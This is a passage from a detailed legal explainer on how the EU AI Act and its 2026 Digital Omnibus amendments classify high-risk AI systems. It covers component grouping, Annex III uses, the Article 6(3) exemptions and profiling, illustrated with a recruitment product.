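# High-risk classification of AI components and human oversight under the EU AI Act

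## What the AI Act regulates and when its high-risk rules apply

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, and requires disclosure for chatbots and tools that generate synthetic media. Most systems carry no duties under the Act; the European Commission cites an estimate of 85 percent, made when it was preparing the proposal. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are lawful but could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI used in robot-assisted surgery among its examples.

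*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It narrowed one of the definitions that decide what is high-risk and postponed the high-risk rules, so the 2024 text of the Act is no longer reliable. The regulation contains only the changes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows them within the Act, with additions in green and deletions in red.

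### Systems, models and components

The Act classifies AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that operate with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference separates AI systems from ordinary software. For example, a program that has learned from past hiring which job applications to put first makes inferences, while one that lists them by date of arrival does not. Besides systems that use machine learning, the European Commission includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that human specialists have encoded.

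An AI model is the trained part that produces the inferences. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out that the Act defines general-purpose AI models but not AI models in general. The closest the Act comes to a general definition is in recital 97, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles. According to that recital, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own"; they need further components, "such as for example a user interface".

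"Component" is the broadest of the three terms. It covers models, document parsers, ranking modules, content filters and conventional code. It also covers AI agents, which are programs that take in information from their environment and act on it, for instance by calling other programs. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface, which typically makes it an AI system as well. An agent inside a larger product can therefore be both a component of one system and a candidate for classification itself, so developers have to decide which parts to assess together before they classify anything.

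The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the definition of a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, built on a language model from a larger firm, and a hospital uses it to hire nurses. The software company is the provider of the system, the larger firm is the provider of the model, and the hospital is the deployer. If the hospital had built the tool for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer.

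### Why models have their own chapter

The same language model can filter spam in one product and rank nurses in another. Only the ranking tool can deprive someone of a job, and the model's developer may not know that the tool exists. Whether a finished system is high-risk therefore depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

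A test based on intended purpose is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and go into many different systems. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing recounts that the Parliament and the Council of member states' governments added one during negotiations, and that the result regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The high-risk rules are in Chapter III and the model rules in Chapter V. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, treats the split as deliberate and cites recital 97, which calls for a definition of general-purpose models that distinguishes them from AI systems.

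A company that supplies a general-purpose model thus has duties under Chapter V whatever its customers build. The model alone is never a high-risk AI system, but a working system that includes it can be. *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the high-risk requirements apply when a general-purpose system is integrated into a high-risk one.

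Since providers write their own statements of purpose, they might word them to avoid high-risk classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote them. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would also treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. That stretches the wording of Article 3(12), which refers to the use the provider intends, and a court might not follow it. A provider of a general assistant would still be unwise to rely on that argument, since it could avoid the dispute by setting clear and consistent limits across all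 its materials.

### The two routes into the category

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Under the product route, in Article 6(1), the system must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or a safety component of such a product. A safety component is, broadly, a part that protects people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is an examination by an independent body before sale. Under the listed-use route, in Article 6(2), the system must have one of the specific uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use if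 they do only a minor or preparatory task.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act's duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

The provider makes the classification itself, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. If the answer is high-risk, the provider has the following duties:

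- Article 9: it runs a risk management process throughout the system's life.
- Article 10: it uses training, validation and testing data that meet set quality criteria.
- Article 11: it draws up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, for which smaller companies may use a simplified form.
- Article 12: it builds the system to record events automatically in logs.
- Article 13: it gives deployers instructions that let them understand and properly use the system.
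- Article 14: it designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively.
- Article 15: it achieves an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17: it maintains a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures that keep the organisation compliant.
- Articles 18 and 19: it keeps the documentation and the logs under its control for set periods.
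- Article 20: it corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that does not comply.
- Article 43: it puts the system through a conformity assessment before release, which for most listed uses it carries out itself.
- Articles 47 and 48: it signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.
- Article 49: it registers a system with a listed use, in most cases in an EU database.
- Article 72: it monitors how the system performs after release.
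- Article 73: it reports serious incidents to the authorities.

Deployers have a shorter list:

- Article 26: they follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under their control.
- Article 27: public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

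### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Under the amended Article 113, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk by the product route.

In recital 40 of the Omnibus, lawmakers explain that they delayed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had first proposed that the rules apply a set time after it confirmed that enough standards and other support were available, but no later than 16 months after the original date for listed uses and 12 months for products. The final regulation turned those outer limits into fixed dates, so only another amendment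 can change them, even if the standards are delayed further.

The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, but not Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incidents, which are in Chapter IX. These articles have little effect in the meantime because they concern high-risk systems, and the classification rule in Article 6 is postponed.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin get separate treatment under Article 111.

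| System | When the high-risk rules reach it |
|---|---|
| Listed use, first marketed on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| High-risk by the product route, first marketed on or after 2 August 2028 | From the start |
| Either kind, first marketed before its date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Either kind, first marketed before its date and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
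| Part of the EU's large border and justice databases, first marketed before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the decisive date is when the provider first placed a unit of that type and model on the EU market. If the provider of the applicant-ranking tool lawfully sells one copy in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The Act's bans apply regardless of the date of sale.

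Few software products stay the same for two years, so much depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 39 is not quite consistent about this, since one sentence preserves the exemption as long as the design "remains unchanged" but another ends it only after a "significant change". It is therefore unclear whether a small redesign ends the exemption. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines partly by what the provider had planned for in its initial conformity assessment, but an older system will usually never have had such an assessment. A provider that wants to rely on the exemption would do well to keep a dated record of the design as first sold and of each later change, because it may have to show that the system is still the same one.

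### Which texts carry authority

The articles and annexes of the Act are binding. Recitals help to interpret them but cannot override them. Where the wording is open to interpretation, national authorities and courts apply it first, and the Court of Justice of the European Union gives the final ruling on its meaning.

The Commission can also add, amend or remove uses listed in Annex III, and alter the conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption, without a new law. It does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. It must review the list every year. A system's classification can therefore become outdated.

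Harmonised standards are voluntary European technical standards that rank below the Act but have legal effect. Once the Commission cites one in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce a set of standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

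One standard, EN 18286, is now in place and sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act, applicable in any sector and part of a wider suite. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The other standards were still in development that month. EN 18286 helps a provider comply with Article 17, but a well-run quality system does not prove that a particular product is accurate or that people can oversee it, so providers still have to show this themselves.

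Commission guidelines have less weight. They show how the Commission reads the Act and will probably influence national authorities, but the draft guidelines on classification state that they are not binding. The Commission was due to issue that guidance by 2 February 2026. It published the draft on 19 May, and the consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In early December there was no sign that it had done so, so anyone relying on the draft should first check for a final text.

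The draft is already out of date in at least one place. It gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for systems already on the market, but the amended Article 111(2) ties the cut-off to the new application dates. The draft also covers only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and plans others on the requirements. By 1 August 2027, four months before the rules for listed uses begin, the Commission must also publish guidelines on combining the Act's duties with existing product law.

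## Deciding which components are assessed together

A product with six components may contain anywhere from one to six AI systems, and how the components are grouped can change their classification. A CV parser assessed alone would probably qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption for minor or preparatory tasks. If it is assessed together with the ranking model it supplies, it is part of a high-risk system and falls under the same requirements. A provider therefore has to work out how the components connect before it tests any of them against Article 6.

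### Listing the components

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the basic compliance task for a provider of AI agents is to list all of an agent's external actions and data flows, all the systems it connects to and all the people it affects. Most agents share one design, a language model that calls other programs, so one can tell little about an agent's legal status from its design.

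The same method works for products without agents. For each component, the provider records what it receives, what it passes on, and which decision about a person that output can affect. Suppose a company sells employers a recruitment product with these parts:

| Component | Receives | Passes on | Decision it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Applicants' uploaded files | Structured records of education, jobs and skills, to the ranking model | Who gets an interview |
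| Duplicate detector | The same uploaded files | A mark on exact copies, for an administrator to check | None, since every application still goes forward |
| General-purpose language model | The text of each application | A half-page summary, to the recruiter | Who gets an interview |
| Ranking model | The parser's records and the job description | A score and a place in the list, to the recruiter | Who gets an interview |
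| Interview-scheduling agent | Names the recruiter has chosen, and calendars | Proposed times and reminders | None, since the recruiter has already chosen |
| Usage dashboard | Counts of log-ins and processed applications | Monthly charts, to the employer's software administrator | None |

The last column should include intermediate decisions as well as the final one. The European Commission considers that recruitment starts when an employer identifies and attracts potential applicants, and that any analysis influencing who reaches a later stage is in effect filtering. A component that determines who sees a job advertisement therefore belongs on the list, even though nobody has applied yet.

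The components assessed together should include ordinary software. The screen that shows recruiters the scores makes no inferences, but it is part of an AI system because it is that system's user interface. ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the response of a trade association for small developers, asks for a decision tree that separates AI systems from conventional tools such as input validation, threshold alerts and basic statistical functions. This would help a developer who sells such a tool on its own, but a tool that prepares data for a model in a larger system would still be part of that system.

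For an agent, the inventory should cover everything it can do, including actions nobody expects it to take. A scheduling agent with access to the whole applicant database can read the scores, even if scheduling does not require them. Shared databases also create connections that a product diagram can miss, such as when one component stores a field and another reads it weeks later.

### The rule on joint assessment

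No article of the Act explains how to draw the boundary of a system made of several parts. For listed uses, the European Commission proposes a rule in its draft classification guidelines (paragraphs 75 and 76). Under paragraph 75, several AI systems count as one if their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". Splitting the architecture does not avoid this, and a module that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption if the overall system influences key aspects of decisions within a listed use.

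In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments*, the firm's technology lawyer Wesley Horion welcomes the rule as a helpful signal for products whose functions are spread across modules, and expects it to stop providers from splitting systems artificially. The rule also fits the Act, because Article 3(1) defines an AI system by how it turns inputs into outputs, regardless of how it is packaged. Without joint assessment, a provider could divide an applicant-ranking tool into a dozen small steps and call each one procedural.

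A system can materially influence a decision without making it. In recruitment, the European Commission considers it enough that a system appreciably influences the process, for instance by presenting a shortlist, even if recruiters are free to depart from it. Recital 53 of the Act describes a system without material influence as one that has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision.

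In one of the draft's examples, an added function changes the result. A tool that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications set by a recruiter is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the same tool also compares CVs with the description it wrote and recommends suitable candidates, it is high-risk. The writing function is the same, but the tool now uses its output as the standard for judging people.

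Under paragraph 76, a strictly procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still qualify for the exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A separable function falls outside the high-risk rules altogether if the provider puts it into service independently and it contributes nothing to a high-risk purpose. The difference matters because a provider that relies on the exemption still has to show that it meets one of the conditions.

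Law firms differ in emphasis. Freshfields calls the carve-out limited. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that joint assessment could materially change how the exemptions apply, but note that providers can still separate genuinely separable components.

If "feed" were read broadly, nothing would be left of the Article 6(3) exemption for preparatory tasks, because every preparatory task feeds the assessment it prepares. The draft's examples suggest a narrower meaning. The European Commission would exempt a system that organises information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search, and another that checks an applicant's bar membership against an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". In both cases a person evaluates the factual material. If the same material went into a ranking model instead, it would help to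 produce a score, and paragraph 75 would apply.

On that reading, a preparatory component is exempt if it supplies facts to a person, but not if it supplies them to another component that evaluates people. This line is sensible but stricter than the wording of Article 6(3), which does not distinguish between human and automated assessments. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) cautions that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

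The draft does not define "genuinely separable". One practical check is to switch the component off and see whether any applicant's score, summary or place in the list changes. If it does, the component contributes to the decision. The check can miss indirect effects, such as a warning icon that makes a recruiter think less of someone, so the provider should also look at what recruiters see. Separate instructions, separate access rights and the ability to run without the rest of the product all strengthen the case that a component is separable.

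### Whether agents lose the exemption automatically

Paragraph 90 of the draft is harder to reconcile with Article 6. It lists situations in which a component loses the exemption even though it performs only, for example, a narrow procedural task. The first, repeated from paragraph 75, is that the component forms part of a complex system that materially influences an individual decision within a listed use. The same sentence adds, as an alternative, any AI system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems".

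Taken literally, the added words remove the exemption from every component connected to an agent, whatever the agent does. The European Commission would exempt a system that sends applicants personalised emails acknowledging receipt, but under that reading the system would become high-risk as soon as an agent triggered it. Paragraph 75 is narrower, extending joint assessment to agentic systems only if their linked actions or components "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose".

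Published readings of the draft differ. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper presenting a safety benchmark for AI agents, interprets the draft to mean that when a use involves several AI systems linked through their actions, the whole is high-risk. It concludes that this could bring all general-purpose models into the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft more narrowly and applies the rule to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

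The narrower reading fits Article 6 better. The exemption in Article 6(3) depends on the task a system performs and whether it materially influences the outcome of a decision. The only express exclusion from the exemption is for profiling, which broadly means automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Non-binding guidelines cannot add another exclusion for systems that are connected to other systems.

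The draft also supports this reading. Paragraph 76 keeps the exemption available to separable functions that are linked to a high-risk system, which would make little sense if a link were enough to lose it. Paragraph 90 refers back to paragraph 72, which deals with the meaning of "natural persons". The intended reference is almost certainly to paragraph 75, so paragraph 90 is probably a summary of the rule there that accidentally omits its condition.

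*Boiling the Frog* overlooks that condition. Its conclusion about models also fails because Article 6 classifies only systems.

There is still a reasonable argument for treating agents strictly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that the Act tacitly assumes that developers can draw meaningful bounds around a system at deployment and that its risks stay relatively stable. Both assumptions are harder to maintain for agents because they plan and adapt over long sequences of actions. An agent that chooses its own tools might combine a calendar entry with an applicant's file in a way its developer never planned, and the provider's division of the system into separate components would then mean little.

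Under the narrower reading, a component is assessed with the rest of the system unless the provider can show that it is separable. A provider that cannot say which outputs will reach a hiring decision cannot show this, so the component remains in the assessment. The literal reading of paragraph 90 would add only the components that the provider can show are separable, which are the least likely to affect anyone's application.

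Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports that business groups objected to this part of the draft during the consultation because they feared it would cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, asks the Commission in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) to revise paragraph 90 along with paragraphs 11 and 12, on intended purpose. It argues that the three paragraphs together "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category", meaning AI systems that are built on general-purpose models and can serve many purposes.

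Correcting paragraph 90 would answer only part of that objection. If a provider markets an agent for any office task without excluding hiring, hiring would still be part of the agent's intended purpose under paragraph 12, so its linked actions may serve a high-risk purpose even on the narrower reading. *Boiling the Frog* gives the example of an employee using a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. The agent's classification would then depend more on how its provider presented it than on how many systems it connects.

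ACT asks the Commission to confirm that a system with a clearly limited purpose should not become high-risk just because its underlying model could do more. The request is consistent with paragraph 12 as drafted, and the Commission could grant it without weakening the rule on joint assessment.

Civil society groups argued for a stricter position than the trade associations. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe argues that a system which materially influences decisions should stay high-risk even if it appears to meet one of the exemption's conditions. This does not support the literal reading of paragraph 90 because, like the trade associations' position, it depends on influence over a decision, so a harmless component linked to an agent would not be high-risk under it.

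Until the Commission adopts a final text, a provider that exempts a component connected to an agent should record why. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider whose classification contradicts them needs to document its reasoning. That reasoning will be more convincing if technical limits support it. Nannini and colleagues recommend minimising an agent's privileges through controls outside the generative model. For example, a provider can give a scheduling agent an account with no access to applicants' scores, rather than rely on the model to follow an instruction to ignore them.

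### The recruitment product, part by part

The ranking model is part of the high-risk system under any interpretation, and the other components are easiest to judge by their connection to it. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a nearly identical product, a matching tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, a "top 5" list or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can override its results, but the rankings remain a primary input to their decisions.

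To remove the ranking function, the company would have to stop evaluating applicants and, for instance, list applications in order of arrival. Replacing it with a simpler statistical model would be risky. CADE reports that CDT Europe opposes suggestions to exclude systems based on two long-established statistical methods, linear and logistic regression, because these systems can also seriously affect people's rights.

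The CV parser is assessed together with the ranking model because the model scores the records the parser produces. If the parser drops a foreign degree, the applicant's score may fall, and a recruiter can't tell from the list that anything is missing. The parser could be assessed separately if the ranking model read the original files and the parser only filled a database for recruiters to search. It would then resemble the CV organiser that the European Commission would exempt. The search function would have to stay neutral, however, because sorting results by suitability would also be ranking.

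The parser's use in this product should not determine how the same parser is classified when sold elsewhere. A supplier may offer it to archives and insurers as well as to recruitment companies. The wording of paragraph 90 could make the parser itself high-risk because one customer connected it to a ranking model. Under Article 6, it makes more sense to treat the combined recruitment system as high-risk and to classify the parser, when sold separately, by its own intended purpose. The supplier may still have to give the recruitment company information and assistance.

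The language model that writes summaries also belongs in the same assessment, though the case is less clear. The draft's recruitment examples do not include a summariser. In the nearest comparisons, the European Commission says that software displaying an unaltered employment history may fall outside the listed use, but it places competence profiles that affect who makes the shortlist within that use. A summary is closer to a profile, because the model determines which facts the recruiter reads first and which are left out. A recruiter with 200 applications may never open the original of one whose summary looks weak.

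The company could replace the summaries with word-for-word extracts in the same fixed fields for every applicant, or produce the summaries only after the hiring decision, for the archive. Telling the model to avoid opinions would be a weaker safeguard, because a selection of accurate facts can still favour one applicant over another.

The duplicate detector, as described in the table, is outside the group of components assessed together. It reads the uploaded files directly, marks exact copies for an administrator, and leaves every application in the queue. Switching it off would not change any applicant's score. The European Commission gives a similar example from visa processing, in which a system that marks exact duplicate attachments can be exempt if it does not filter out or hide documents.

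If the detector instead deleted applications automatically, it would belong to the high-risk system even if it used fixed matching rules and made no inferences, because it would determine whose records the ranking model received. This would matter most if the detector also deleted near matches. It might treat two sisters with the same surname, address and university as one applicant and delete the second application before it reached the ranking model.

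Read literally, paragraph 90 removes the interview-scheduling agent's exemption because it is an agent connected to other systems. On the narrower reading, it can keep the exemption, since it starts work after a recruiter has chosen whom to interview and sends nothing back that could affect the choice. The European Commission itself treats a scheduler that connects to calendar tools, proposes times and sends reminders as exempt, because its purpose is purely logistical.

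Small changes would bring the agent within the listed use for recruitment, such as letting it invite the ten highest-ranked applicants without waiting for a recruiter, or drop anyone who takes more than two days to reply. Nannini and colleagues also place an agent that routes interview scheduling by applicants' attributes within that use. The scheduler in the Commission's example lets candidates ask for sign language interpretation or a longer interview. If the ranking model could read those requests, the agent would be passing signs of disability to a component that scores people. Giving the agent its own account, limited to calendars and contact details, would help prevent this and make it easier to prove that the agent and the ranking model are separate.

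The usage dashboard is outside the recruitment system, and it may not be an AI system if it only counts log-ins and applications. Adding a panel that flags promising applicants would make it part of the recruitment system. If the dashboard used AI to compare individual recruiters' performance, it could be high-risk by itself, because Annex III separately lists systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The recruiters would then be the people affected.

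The European Commission would exempt a tool that checks past hiring decisions for bias from high-risk classification if it analyses anonymised records of completed decisions and plays no part in current recruitment. It would not exempt a tool that looks for inconsistent decisions by evaluating the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them, because that is profiling.

The boundary can move when the company updates the product. If the company removed the ranking model, the summaries would be the main reason to treat the product as high-risk, and replacing them with neutral extracts might remove that reason too. An update can also widen the boundary. If a new version of the ranking model used the scheduling agent's log of how quickly applicants replied, the agent would come inside the boundary even if its own code had not changed.

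## Checking a system against the listed high-risk uses and the exemption

After deciding which components to assess together, a provider establishes the intended purpose of the resulting system and compares it with the uses in Annex III. If the purpose matches none of them, the provider has nothing more to do under this route. If it matches one, the provider can still check whether the system qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). An exempt system doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements, but its provider must document the reasoning and register the system, so it is worth checking the list carefully before considering the exemption.

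### Establishing the intended purpose

The European Commission looks at contracts, terms of service and usage policies, as well as the materials named in Article 3(12), to establish a system's intended purpose. It expects the description of that purpose to cover what the system can do and to set out each context if the system suits several. The provider makes this assessment before it puts the system on the market, so it does not matter whether any customer has used a function. A ranking feature that is switched off by default is still part of the intended purpose if the manual explains how to turn it on.

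General-purpose AI systems are the hardest to assess. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, such a system can have a high-risk purpose if the provider markets it broadly without excluding high-risk uses, or if the provider excludes those uses in one document but promotes them in another. For example, if an office assistant's terms of service forbid its use in hiring but the company's website has a template called "Shortlist your applicants", the European Commission would treat hiring as an intended use.

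Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough on its own, because Article 3(12) gives those terms no priority over the sales materials. Otherwise, a provider could sell a system to recruiters, exclude recruitment in the contract and leave its customers with the provider's duties.

The rule on silence has a weaker basis in the Act. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the European Commission describes as use outside the intended purpose by definition. Yet paragraph 12 treats foreseeable high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose when the provider has not excluded them. The two positions are compatible only if broad marketing counts as inviting customers to use the system for anything it can do. That is plausible for an assistant sold "for every task in your office", but much less so for a spreadsheet-tidying tool whose materials never mention evaluating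 people.

For the office assistant, consistent limits would mean naming the excluded uses in the usage policy, repeating them in the instructions, and removing the shortlisting template and any sales demonstration that involves applicants. Technically blocking requests for those uses would make the limits more convincing, although the draft does not require it.

One high-risk purpose among many is enough to make a system high-risk. But in its chapter on credit scoring, the European Commission would limit the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose. If authorities take the same approach elsewhere, the provider of an assistant that can rank applicants and take meeting notes would have to show that it ranks applicants accurately, but would not have to meet the high-risk requirements for the note-taking.

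### Comparing the purpose with Annex III

The list in Annex III is exhaustive. A system can operate in one of the eight areas, and even do harm there, without having a listed use. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Area | Within a listed use | Outside the listed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Scores applicants' answers in an online test and ranks them for interview | Suggests changes to a CV and shows them only to the applicant |
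| Education | Proposes marks for exams that count towards a final grade | Corrects a learner's pronunciation, for the learner's own benefit |
| Credit | Calculates a score from income and payment behaviour to support a mortgage decision | Values the property offered as collateral |
| Public benefits | Recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit | Works out which office should handle an application |

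The CV assistant falls outside the listed use, even though it may well affect who gets the job, because the applicant controls it and the employer takes no part.

In education, the high-risk list covers evaluation that counts towards a grade or qualification, but not feedback that helps someone learn. A learning assistant that recommends exercises is not covered. According to the European Commission, it is covered if it also produces a report at the end of each unit and the teacher uses that report when deciding grades. The developer therefore has to decide, and state in the instructions, whether teachers may use the reports for grading.

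The same function can also be high-risk in one area but not in another. Annex III expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud from the listed use for credit, and the European Commission applies that exclusion when fraud detection is the system's main purpose. The listed uses for public benefits and for life and health insurance have no such exclusion. A system that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefit is therefore high-risk even if a case handler investigates every flag, because a flag can delay a payment or lead to a refusal.

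Several listed uses, including credit scoring, cover only "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. A system that assesses only companies from their balance sheets is outside the listed use for credit, but one that also assesses individuals is inside it. The draft is inconsistent about sole traders. Paragraph 73 counts them as natural persons in their business dealings, but the example below it treats the credit score of an unincorporated business as outside the listed use if the score uses only business data. Sole traders are personally liable for their debts, so a refusal affects them much as it would any other borrower. A provider that scores them would be safer following paragraph 73.

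The European Commission's draft also limits the listed use for credit to essential services. It treats ordinary loans, mortgages and bank accounts as essential, but not premium credit cards or holiday loans. The provider has to show that its system serves only non-essential services. Point 5(b) of Annex III doesn't make this distinction and refers only to the creditworthiness of natural persons. The limit comes from the heading above point 5(b) and from recital 58, so a provider that scores applicants for holiday loans and claims to be outside the list is relying heavily on a draft that isn't binding.

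### The four conditions for the exemption

A system with a listed use can be exempt from high-risk classification if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk by the product route. According to the European Commission, a provider whose system meets a condition does not also have to prove that the system is harmless, since lawmakers accepted that some risk might remain.

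Point (a) covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task. The examples in Recital 53 are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The European Commission adds a system that sorts school applications by the year group applied for, and one that spots incomplete forms so that staff can return them. It also exempts a calculator that works out a student's average grade from marks and weights a teacher has already set. The result may largely determine the final grade, but the system only does arithmetic and makes no judgment of its own.

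The system does not meet the condition if it makes a value judgement about the material, such as by scoring or ranking it, or by labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person who will decide. The tool that writes job descriptions is exempt when a recruiter supplies the required qualifications. The European Commission would treat it as high-risk if it worked out those qualifications from a general description of the post, because it would then be setting the standard that applicants have to meet.

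Point (b) covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity. A person must already have reached a result, which the system may refine but not replace. For example, a tool may check a teacher's finished exam paper for grammar, ambiguous wording and inconsistencies with the marking scheme, as long as it does not alter the content or difficulty. The European Commission also accepts systems that flag contradictions in a finished decision or link its conclusions to the evidence.

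This condition fails if the system offers a substantially different solution, or if its changes affect the rights or the legal or economic position of the people concerned. The second limit is a problem for tools that look for errors, since a useful one will sometimes reveal that a decision was wrong. The sensible reading is that the system may point out the contradiction, but a person has to reopen the case and decide it again, because a system that supplied the corrected outcome would be doing the original task itself.

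Point (c) covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from them. Recital 53 gives the example of checking whether a teacher's grading is consistent. If a teacher who has always given high marks for an assignment suddenly gives several students low marks for similar work, the system may flag the change, and a person may then investigate and adjust the grades. Of the four conditions, this one gives a system the largest role, because its findings can lead to a different decision.

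The European Commission considers the condition met only if the original assessment is complete, the system only compares it with earlier ones, and any change gets proper human review. The reviewer has to consider what the first assessor considered, so the system should explain any discrepancy it flags. A system would fail the condition if it learned criteria from past decisions and proposed a new outcome, or if it suggested outcomes in live cases.

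Point (d) covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking files. These tasks must come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. The European Commission considers the output's role in the decision and how close the output is to the final step. Providing general information qualifies as preparatory, but recommending an outcome in the particular case or evaluating that case does not.

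Three tools for officials who decide on benefits illustrate the limits of the exemption. The first lists legal provisions and internal guidelines that may be relevant, without analysing any application, so its task is preparatory. The second answers factual questions about the file, such as the applicant's age, and is exempt if the official reviews the information. The third answers legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies for care benefits. The European Commission treats it as high-risk, even though the official remains responsible for the decision, because the official acts on its answer about the individual case.

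### The bar on profiling

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of an individual, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Since AI systems always process data automatically, the provider only has to check whether the system uses personal data to evaluate someone.

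Handling personal data does not by itself amount to profiling, which requires an evaluation of people. The European Commission notes that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because an evaluation involves some prediction, assessment or judgement about them. A customs system that estimates which consignments might break import rules does not profile anyone either, as long as it evaluates the goods rather than people.

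The education examples are stricter than this explanation suggests. The European Commission considers that a system profiles children if it assigns them to schools by home address, catchment area, available places and siblings already enrolled. One could equally say that it applies fixed rules to known facts and predicts nothing about any child. A provider of such a system should not assume that simple criteria protect it from the bar, particularly if the system's output decides where someone studies or works.

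Pattern detection raises a similar problem. A tool that follows one teacher's marks over several years comes close to evaluating that teacher's behaviour, yet recital 53 presents it as exempt. The exemption probably depends on what the tool reports. A tool that identifies unusual decisions for someone to re-examine is checking the decisions, but one that produces a reliability score for each teacher is profiling, and it might also fall under the separate listed use for monitoring workers.

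### The parser, the duplicate detector and the ranking model

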